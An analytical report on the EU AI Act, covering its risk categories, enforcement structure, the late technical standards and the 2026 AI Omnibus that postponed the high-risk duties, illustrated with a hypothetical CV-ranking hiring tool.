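# The EU AI Act's delays and uneven national enforcement, and whether they weaken it as a regulatory model

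## What does the AI Act require, and what would make it a successful model?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted the final text in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations rather than binding rules like the EU's, as the legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

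Those rules take effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually known as the AI Omnibus, delayed some stages and changed several of the rules.

The Act can apply to companies based outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, contains the scope and definitions. A provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in the course of its work. The Act covers a Californian provider that sells hiring software in Spain, and any foreign provider or deployer whose system's output people use in the EU. It does not cover military and national-security systems, or systems that exist only for scientific research.

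### Four levels of risk

The Act treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It sorts AI systems into four risk levels, mostly by what people use them for.

The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The AI Omnibus added the ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers "nudification" apps and other systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

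The next level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for an employer. Companies may sell and use these only if they meet a long list of duties. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is openness. The provider of an image generator, for example, must mark its output so that others can detect it as artificial. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk, and the Act places almost no requirements on them, although every provider and deployer must take some steps to build its staff's understanding of AI.

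The same technology can fall into different risk levels depending on where it is used, so the usual picture of this scheme as a pyramid simplifies the law. Emotion recognition, for instance, is banned in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions, and is high-risk elsewhere.

### Two routes to high-risk

Most of the Act's obligations, and most of the debate about it, concern high-risk systems. *Article 6*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces with the 2026 changes, sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

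One route to high-risk status runs through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that steers a surgical robot would normally meet both conditions. The AI Omnibus narrowed this route slightly. A component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, which covers cars, aircraft and now also machinery, the duties reach manufacturers almost entirely through the product's own law.

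The other route runs through use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives the full list, which has eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces
- critical infrastructure, such as the safety components of a power or water supply
- education, including admissions and the marking of exams
- employment, from filtering applications to monitoring staff
- essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scores, and life and health insurance
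- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

A system in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that sorts incoming documents by type might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so a tool that scores job candidates is unlikely to. The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but authorities see the reasoning only if they request it. The exemption therefore relies heavily on the honesty and competence of providers, who have the most to gain from claiming it.

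The duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Some of the short descriptions below follow the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's Federal Network Agency. A company that sells CV-ranking software will have to do the following, among other things:

- It must look for the risks its system poses and reduce them, in a process that it repeats throughout the system's life.
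- It must train and test the system on data that meet quality criteria, which include being representative enough of the people concerned and a check for bias.
- It must write technical documentation before the system goes on sale, detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies.
- It must design the system so that a person can oversee it, which includes being able to disregard its output or stop it.
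- It must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure that demonstrates before sale that the system meets the requirements.

The type of system determines who performs that last check. The seller of CV-ranking software assesses its own product. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to test and certify. A medical device goes through the procedure in medical-device law, and that procedure also covers the AI requirements.

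Deployers have lighter duties. An employer that buys the ranking software must follow its instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system.

### General-purpose AI models

Large language models have many uses, so a scheme based on use cannot classify them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, but Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, with later updates). The chapter covers models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and those of the French company Mistral, and grades them by capability.

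Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation and give the companies that build on the model the information they need. The Act specifies the contents of both in its annexes, which are listed by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency. The provider must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The most capable models are classed as carrying "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until a year later.

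The two sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a start-up builds a hiring tool on Mistral's model, Mistral has the duties for the model, and the start-up has the high-risk duties for the tool.

### A law on the pattern of product safety

The AI Act follows much the same pattern the EU has used for decades to regulate lifts, toys and medical devices. Legislators write broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a percentage. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI.

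A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard, with some legal force, once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it must build the whole case for compliance itself, without knowing in advance whether an authority will accept it.

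Next, the provider or a notified body checks the system before it is sold. A notifying authority in each country approves and monitors the notified bodies. The provider then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, and may sell the system throughout the EU. After that, market surveillance authorities investigate systems on sale, order corrections and can take a system off the market.

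This design spares parliamentarians from guessing at technical thresholds and lets engineers revise a standard without reopening the law. But each stage depends on the one before it. If the standards are late, companies face duties with no agreed way to meet them, and notified bodies have no agreed criteria for their assessments. The European Union gave late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

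The design also probably suits the surgical robot better than the hiring tool, and most of the uses listed in Annex III are closer to the hiring tool. An inspector can load a lift cable until it breaks, but no comparable measurement exists for whether a ranking of job applicants respects the right to equal treatment. The people who write the standard must therefore either settle a contested question of fairness or leave it open.

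This structure only partly covers general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for them as of October 2026. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which helps providers show compliance but gives them no presumption of conformity.

### Who enforces what

National authorities do most of the enforcement for AI systems. Each member state must name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. If a state names several market surveillance authorities, one serves as the single point of contact for the public, the European Commission and other states, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 separate responsibilities at national level.

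Different authorities also share enforcement within each country. *Article 74*, the rule on market surveillance, which the European Commission reproduces online, makes the authority that already polices medical devices responsible for the AI in them, and financial supervisors responsible for the AI that banks use for their financial services. For AI used in policing, border control and the courts, states must choose their data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. All of these authorities can demand documentation and training data from providers of high-risk systems, but they can demand source code only when other ways of testing the system have failed. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to them.

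The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose AI models. The AI Omnibus also gave it sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that include AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model, while the Dutch authorities supervise a Dutch start-up's hiring tool built on the same model. A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's remit can refer the case to the AI Office, which must reply within four months that it will act or explain why it will not.

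The maximum fine depends on the type of breach. The figures come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* and, for general-purpose AI models, the European Commission's *Article 101*. Percentages are of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems in its charge |
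| Breaking most other duties for AI systems, including the high-risk and marking duties | €15 million or 3% | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems in its charge |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies false or incomplete information | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems in its charge |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose AI models, intentionally or through negligence | €15 million or 3% | The Commission, through the AI Office |

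For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for breaching the rules on high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies to breaches of the rules for AI systems, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €350,000 even for a banned practice. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to cooperate or comply.

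Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, although police forces, welfare offices and border agencies are the main users of several of the systems listed in Annex III.

### Protection, cost and adoption

People who call the AI Act a model may mean that it works in Europe or that the rest of the world will follow it. A law can also work and still cost too much, so there are three separate tests: whether the Act works in Europe, whether its cost is acceptable, and whether other countries follow it.

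The Act passes the test of protection if its duties apply, companies and public bodies comply with them, and authorities act against those that do not. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. In December 2026, a company selling a biased CV-ranking tool cannot breach the high-risk duties, because they do not yet apply, though it may well be breaking older laws on discrimination or data protection. The bans do apply, but they offer little protection in a country where no authority has the power to enforce them. The number of fines is a poor measure of protection, since a country may have none because its companies comply or because its regulator does not act.

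The Act's burden includes spending on lawyers, engineers' time and the notified body's fees. It also includes slower development, with products that reach Europeans late or never and research that moves elsewhere. These effects are harder to see because nobody can observe a Europe without the AI Act. Some burden is inevitable, and the question is whether the protection justifies it. The Act's first article pairs "a high level of protection" with "supporting innovation", so both standards come from the Act itself. By 2026 the European Union was conceding that the burden was "heavier than expected".

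The Act passes the test of adoption if other governments write similar laws or if companies apply its rules worldwide. Both are usually called the Brussels effect. Whether a company applies the rules worldwide depends on whether it finds one global product cheaper than a separate European one. An American company that follows the Act only for its European customers does not count, because the law requires it to. Adoption is a fair test because the European Commission itself says the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

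The Act can do well on one test and badly on another. Postponing the high-risk duties delays both the costs to companies and the protection for the public. Missing standards can hurt on both counts, because companies spend money guessing what the law requires, and their guesses may not protect the people their systems assess. Governments that care more about speed might not copy the Act even if it protected Europeans well at a reasonable cost. Governments can also copy a law years before anyone knows whether it works, and copying the text is much easier than setting up standards bodies, notified bodies and inspectorates. A country that adopted Annex III without these institutions would have nobody to check whether companies complied.

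## Which deadlines slipped, and why?

The original text of the AI Act phased in its duties from February 2025 to August 2027, beginning with the bans and ending with the rules for AI in regulated products. The early deadlines did not change. The deadlines for high-risk systems slipped the most.

The table compares the original timetable with the present one. Most dates appear in Cooley (2026), a law firm's guide to the AI Omnibus, or in the European Parliament's research note. "Met" means that a rule took effect on its original date, whether or not companies comply with it. In a regulatory sandbox, companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision.

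| Rule or task | Original date | Present date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Met |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | 31 August 2025 | Missed twice; one standard in place by October 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | Missed |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Met |
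| Naming of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Missed by many states |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft in June 2026 | Missed |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Met |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Met |
| Marking of AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Met |
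| Marking of AI-generated content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Postponed by 4 months |
| At least one sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Postponed by 12 months |
| High-risk duties, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk duties, Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |
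| Bans on "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Added |

A ban on social scoring needs little preparation, because a company complies by not doing it. But the high-risk duties depend on technical standards, guidance on who must comply, and national authorities that approve the testers, all of which were late.

### Late standards

CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write the standards, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission sent them its request in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The final text came out in July 2024, after Parliament and the Council had changed much of the proposal. That left the committee about nine months to finish standards that matched the final text.

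The committee was already behind. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) records that in September 2024 the two bodies told the Commission of "significant delays". In April 2025 they said the standards would be ready in 2026, Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission nevertheless issued a new request on 23 June 2025 with a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. That deadline seems unlikely to have been a real target, but the new request was also meant to bring the 2023 version into line with the final Act.

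The standards were hard to write partly because of what the Commission asked for. Its request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards must, where possible, give criteria that an assessor can verify objectively, and they must also reduce risks to fundamental rights. JTC 21 also could not simply adopt existing international standards, because the Commission allows this only where they fit the Act's definitions and aims.

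In September 2025, the committee's secretariat gave national officials its own explanation for the delay. Its slides, available as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), describe the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. Companies, researchers, consumer groups and others from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The slides put the first finished standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. (They give the Commission's deadline as August 2026, but the date in the decision is August 2025.) So almost a year before the high-risk duties were due to begin, the people writing the standards expected to finish them at about the time the duties began, or later.

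The next month, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft European standard normally goes to a public enquiry, where national standards bodies and others comment on it, and then to a formal vote. The two bodies had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts before the wider working groups saw them. They also decided to skip the formal vote on any draft that did well in the enquiry. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

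When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote to save time, comments from the enquiry wait for the next edition of the standard. A consumer group that finds a weak test for bias may see it corrected only after companies have built their products around the first edition. The law firm CMS reported that several members of JTC 21 warned the shortcut could undermine consensus. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Because these standards will settle contested questions about fairness, it matters who writes them and who can observe the drafting.

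### One standard out of ten subjects

The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The standard could give a presumption of conformity only once its reference appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission has since published the reference, and its decision made the standard applicable for this purpose on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This is why some accounts, including the European Parliament's, date the standard to October.

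EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, such as who is responsible for compliance and how the company monitors a product after sale. A seller of CV-ranking software can use it to set up its procedures, but it does not specify how accurate the ranking must be or how to test whether the software treats women and men equally. Other subjects on the Commission's list cover those questions, and the standards for them were still in development as of October 2026.

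Counts of JTC 21's output can overstate its progress. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, reports that the committee has published 18 standards and is developing 35. But the 18 include technical reports and documents on other matters, such as environmentally sustainable AI and the skills of professional AI ethicists.

The remaining standards could still be late for the new dates. As of January 2026, several were not due until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If the last standards take as long, companies will have the full set in about July 2027, five months before the Annex III duties begin. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would probably have to extend it for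 any standard that arrives later.

### Late guidance and missing authorities

The Commission was late with its own work too. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice on general-purpose AI models, but the Commission published it on 10 July. The duties the code explains still took effect on time, which left companies little more than three weeks to study it.

The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due on 2 February 2026 but were still a draft in June, when Mondaq's *EU AI Act* described them. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and several AI systems that together influence a decision about someone count as one system. Both points affect whether a company has high-risk duties, so a firm that sells a chain of small, harmless-looking AI tools for recruitment would want to know them before designing the product.

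Member states caused the remaining delay, as many missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Without a notifying authority to approve notified bodies, a manufacturer that needs an outside assessment may be unable to get one. The AI Omnibus partly remedies this. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies that already work under certain product laws, such as those on medical devices, may assess the AI in those products under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the Annex I duties begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers that seek certification early.

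### The campaign to "stop the clock"

Companies began pressing for more time well before the Commission agreed to it. *Making digital regulation work*, a March 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reported interviews with 23 AI providers, including the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. It called the timetable for applying the standards unrealistic for most organisations, especially smaller ones. The study came from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to an American venture capital firm that invests in AI, so its sponsors had an interest in the answer.

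On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter under the slogan "stop the clock". They asked for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and on the duties for general-purpose AI models that were due to start a month later. The next day a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asked for 24 more months for the high-risk rules only, because the standards were coming too slowly.

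The Commission kept its word on general-purpose models but soon changed its position on the high-risk rules. In September 2025 it invited comments on a planned package of simpler digital rules, and the consumer body ANEC (2025) devoted its reply to a possible postponement of the AI Act. CADE reported that some governments also wanted to freeze parts of the Act.

By the time the Commission received the request for a delay, it was already looking for laws to simplify as part of a wider programme of cutting back rules. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had done much to prompt that programme. From February 2025 the Commission put forward ten "omnibus" packages, on subjects from agriculture to defence, after EU leaders had called for simpler legislation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an EEAS press release on the final approval of the AI Omnibus, lists the packages.

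### Conditional dates, then fixed ones

The Commission presented its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to reduce paperwork for business, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards and other support, rather than simply set later dates.

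Under this plan, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission decided that companies had adequate means to comply, and those for Annex I systems twelve months after. If the decision never came, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The idea directly addresses the complaint about standards. Companies would not have had to comply much before the standards were ready, and early standards would have brought earlier protection. But a company could not have known its deadline until six months beforehand, which is very little time to redesign a product. The plan would also have let the Commission, itself late with its guidelines, decide when the law began. And it might have weakened the pressure on the standards committee, some of whose members work for companies that gain from a later start.

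Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, the latest that the Commission's plan allowed. The EU cited the late preparations and the time needed to adapt. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will not start early even if every standard is ready by the spring of 2027. If the standards are late again, the duties will still start on the fixed dates unless the EU changes the law a second time.

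Under the AI Omnibus, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", to give legal certainty and avoid further delays. It must publish guidelines on how the AI duties fit with product law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties apply. It faces no penalty for missing these dates. The new timetable therefore depends on the same kind of preparatory work as the old one, but allows a little more time for it.

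### A race against August 2026

The postponement had to become law before 2 August 2026, or the original duties for Annex III systems would have taken effect. The EU therefore separated the AI changes from the rest of the package and fast-tracked them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. Negotiations on the proposed changes to data protection and other digital laws proceeded more slowly.

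Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over Annex I, the list of product laws, delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Early on 7 May, they reached a deal that included moving machinery to Section B of Annex I.

The Commission had proposed to stop requiring providers to register their systems if they judge them exempt from the high-risk category. In the compromise, Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the form. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to look for bias.

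Two parliamentary committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light*, 2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). Few members voted against the deal in the full Parliament, but more than a quarter of those who took part abstained.

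The Council's decision on 29 June 2026 completed the adoption of the amending law. The final text from the European Parliament and Council (2026) records that decision and Parliament's position of 16 June, and the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the Council's date. The European Parliament's research note gives 29 May as the date of final adoption, which cannot be right because neither the committees nor the full Parliament had yet voted on the deal. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, the date in its official title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

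Companies spent the first half of 2026 not knowing whether their duties would begin that August. Careful providers had to prepare for the old date, while competitors that bet on the delay saved money. Fixed dates help companies plan for the next deadline, but they came too late for companies deciding whether to prepare for August.

### Two bans added to a law about delay

The AI Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. It banned AI systems that create intimate images, video or audio without consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The law lists these as two bans, while the Commission counts them as one. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with no exemption for systems already on the market.

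Agence Europe traces the ban on nudification to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. Unlike small apps advertised as a way to undress people in photographs, Grok is a general tool, so a ban covering only systems built for that purpose would not have applied to it.

To deal with this, the legislators made it illegal for a provider to sell a system meant to produce such material. A provider also breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards could include filters on requests and outputs, training the model to refuse, or ways for victims to report abuse. A provider with such safeguards does not break the law just because one determined user gets round them, but it must respond to misuse that it observes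 or that people report.

Whether a deployer breaches the ban depends on its purpose. A design studio that uses an image generator for ordinary advertising does not breach it just because the generator lacks proper safeguards, but it does if it sets out to make intimate images of someone without their consent. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish depictions or images of people who cannot be identified.

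Much will depend on what authorities accept as "reasonable and adequate". The text refers to the state of the art, which changes quickly, and no harmonised standard defines it, so providers must work out for themselves which safeguards are good enough. The EU was still willing to apply this rule within about four months of the law taking effect, which shows that it can set a date without a standard when it wants a rule badly enough. For the high-risk duties, it considered a larger version of the same uncertainty too great. The difference in treatment is probably defensible, since the harm here is severe and the prohibited result is easy to recognise, whereas a provider of hiring software may not know what a fair ranking looks like.

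### A technical failure and a political choice

Companies had their own reasons for wanting a pause, but the standards bodies' records support their claim that the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC reported the problem in September 2024, before the campaign began and ten months before the open letter. On 2 August 2026, no standard for the Act had a reference in the Official Journal.

The EU did have alternatives to waiting for the standards. Since standards are voluntary, the duties could legally have applied without them. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" when the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely to arrive within a reasonable time. A provider that follows these gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard. The Commission had already said in April 2025 that it might consider temporary alternatives, yet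 by July 2026 the EU was listing late common specifications and guidance, both of which the Commission controlled, among its reasons for the postponement. Writing specifications for ten difficult subjects might have been no quicker than waiting for JTC 21, but the Commission could at least have finished the guidelines on time.

The original timetable was a political decision. Parliament and the Council gave companies two years from the Act's entry into force to comply with the Annex III rules, and assumed the standards would be ready well before then. They had little basis for this assumption, because the standards were the first of their kind and the committee had to work for more than a year from a text that was still changing. Some of the seemingly technical delay in 2025 therefore resulted from a planning mistake in 2023 and 2024.

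The code of practice for the general-purpose rules was also late, and the same companies asked for a pause, but the Commission refused. That code was only ten weeks late and was published before the duties took effect, while the high-risk standards had no prospect of being ready in time. In July 2025, industry pressure alone was not enough to move a deadline, but it had more effect where the supporting documents were missing.

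Different parts of the postponement have different explanations. The 16-month delay for Annex III systems looks roughly proportionate to the technical problem, since the last standards are expected in April 2027 and a delay of only a year would have left companies almost no time to use them. Late standards are a weaker justification for the extra year for Annex I systems, because those duties were not due until August 2027 and the EU could have waited to see how many standards were ready. Manufacturers do need longer to change a medical device than hiring software, which is some reason for the later date. The EU moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach because of a dispute about whether manufacturers should answer to two sets of rules. That change had little to do with late standards and will remain in place when they are finished.

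## What does the postponement change for people and companies?

Suppose that in October 2026 a software company starts selling a tool in the EU that scores job applicants from their CVs, and a retail chain buys it to help choose whom to interview for jobs in its shops. Under the original timetable, the Act's high-risk duties would have covered the tool from its first day on the market because it is recruitment software. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and they may never apply to this tool.

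### Duties under the old dates and the new ones

The table compares the two timetables for the hiring tool. The sources for the employer's duties are the European Commission's *Article 26* page and *Deployer obligations*, a guide from RTR, Austria's telecoms and broadcasting regulator.

| | Original timetable | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks, check the data for bias, write technical documentation, build in human oversight and assess the tool before the first sale | Avoid the banned practices, help staff to understand AI, and make sure applicants know when they are talking to a chatbot |
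| Employer | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell staff representatives and applicants about it | Avoid the banned practices and help staff to understand AI |
| Applicant | Learn that the employer used AI, and get an explanation of its part in the decision | No equivalent right that is clearly usable |

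Even the duty on staff AI literacy is lighter than it was. Companies originally had to ensure a "sufficient" level of literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They now have to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The applicant's right to an explanation formally began on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed only the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems, set their technical requirements and impose duties on companies, and this right is in a different chapter. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on the right today would therefore probably lose.

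The duty to register high-risk systems in the EU database also kept its date, but the Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. A seller that wanted to register its hiring tool in October 2026 could not do so.

### What a rejected applicant can still use

The applicant's best options are in older laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer can still make such decisions in some cases, such as when the applicant explicitly consents, but must then let the applicant contest the decision and ask a person to review it.

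This right is likely to apply if the tool automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. If recruiters look at the ranking first, the employer will argue that a person made the decision, but a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could cover a ranking that recruiters follow almost without question. Under the AI Act's right to an explanation, the applicant would have avoided this dispute, because that right applies even when a person makes the final decision.

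Equality law also applies, whether a recruiter or a program ranks the applicants. EU law forbids discrimination in recruitment on grounds of sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The applicant does not have to show intent. For example, a scoring rule that marks down career breaks could disadvantage women, and the employer would then have to justify it. Once the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

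The hard part is finding those facts, because a rejected applicant sees only one rejection and the pattern across thousands of applications is in the employer's and provider's records. National equality bodies can obtain the documents that companies keep under the AI Act by asking the market surveillance authority. But the Act did not require the seller of the October 2026 tool to write any such documents, so none may exist.

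EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained during the negotiations that the AI Omnibus seriously weakened the powers of bodies like these. Under the final law, their requests go through the market surveillance authority, but they keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

Since July 2026, the AI Omnibus has also allowed the provider to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias in the tool, if other data would not work and if the provider protects the data and later deletes them. The provider can therefore test its ranking properly now, but its duty to look for bias starts only when the other high-risk duties do.

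The AI Act's bans apply to a tool regardless of when it went on sale. If the hiring tool analysed video interviews to rate how nervous or enthusiastic people seemed, it would probably break the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. A tool that used people's faces to guess their ethnicity or sexual orientation would probably break another ban. But a program that only reads and scores CVs does neither of these things, even if its scores are unfair.

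Staff have some extra protection because, unlike outside applicants, they can have representatives in the workplace. Employers may already have to inform or consult these representatives about new technology, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, confirms that these obligations continue. A works council at the retail chain might learn about the tool this way and object to it. Member states may also keep or adopt laws that favour workers more than the Act does.

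So the applicant can still seek a remedy in several ways after an unfair rejection. The delay mostly postpones the duties meant to prevent unfair rejections. Those duties would have helped people who never suspected that a program had ranked them.

### The exemption for existing systems

Article 111 of the Act covers systems that are already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. The duties apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. The amended version links this cut-off date to the start of the duties, so postponing the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 also postponed the cut-off.

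The hiring tool would have missed the original cut-off of 2 August 2026 by about two months, but it meets the new one with more than a year to spare. A 16-month delay can therefore exempt the tool for as long as it stays on the market without a significant change.

The exemption also covers later copies. According to the preamble of the AI Omnibus, it depends on when the provider first sold a unit of that "type and model". If the provider sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can sell the same design to new customers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk duties. Article 111 also exempts "operators", which include deployers as well as providers, so an employer that buys the tool in 2032 would have no duty under the Act to oversee it or to tell applicants about it.

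Systems sold before August 2026 would have been exempt under either version. The postponement extends the exemption to Annex III systems that reach the market between 2 August 2026 and 1 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the exemption cut-off moved by two years, from August 2026 to 2 August 2028, although the duties themselves were delayed by only one year from August 2027. A medical device launched in early 2027 would originally have had to comply a few months later, but it now falls before the cut-off.

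Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The AI Omnibus kept this date. If a city council uses the hiring tool and the provider designed it for public bodies, people who apply to the council will be protected from then on. The Act sets no such deadline for the retail chain's use of the tool.

The Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, justifies the exemption as providing legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who use existing systems. These reasons are common in product law, and they make sense for a lift already in a building. They are less convincing for software, which is far cheaper to change after sale, and for copies the provider has not yet sold.

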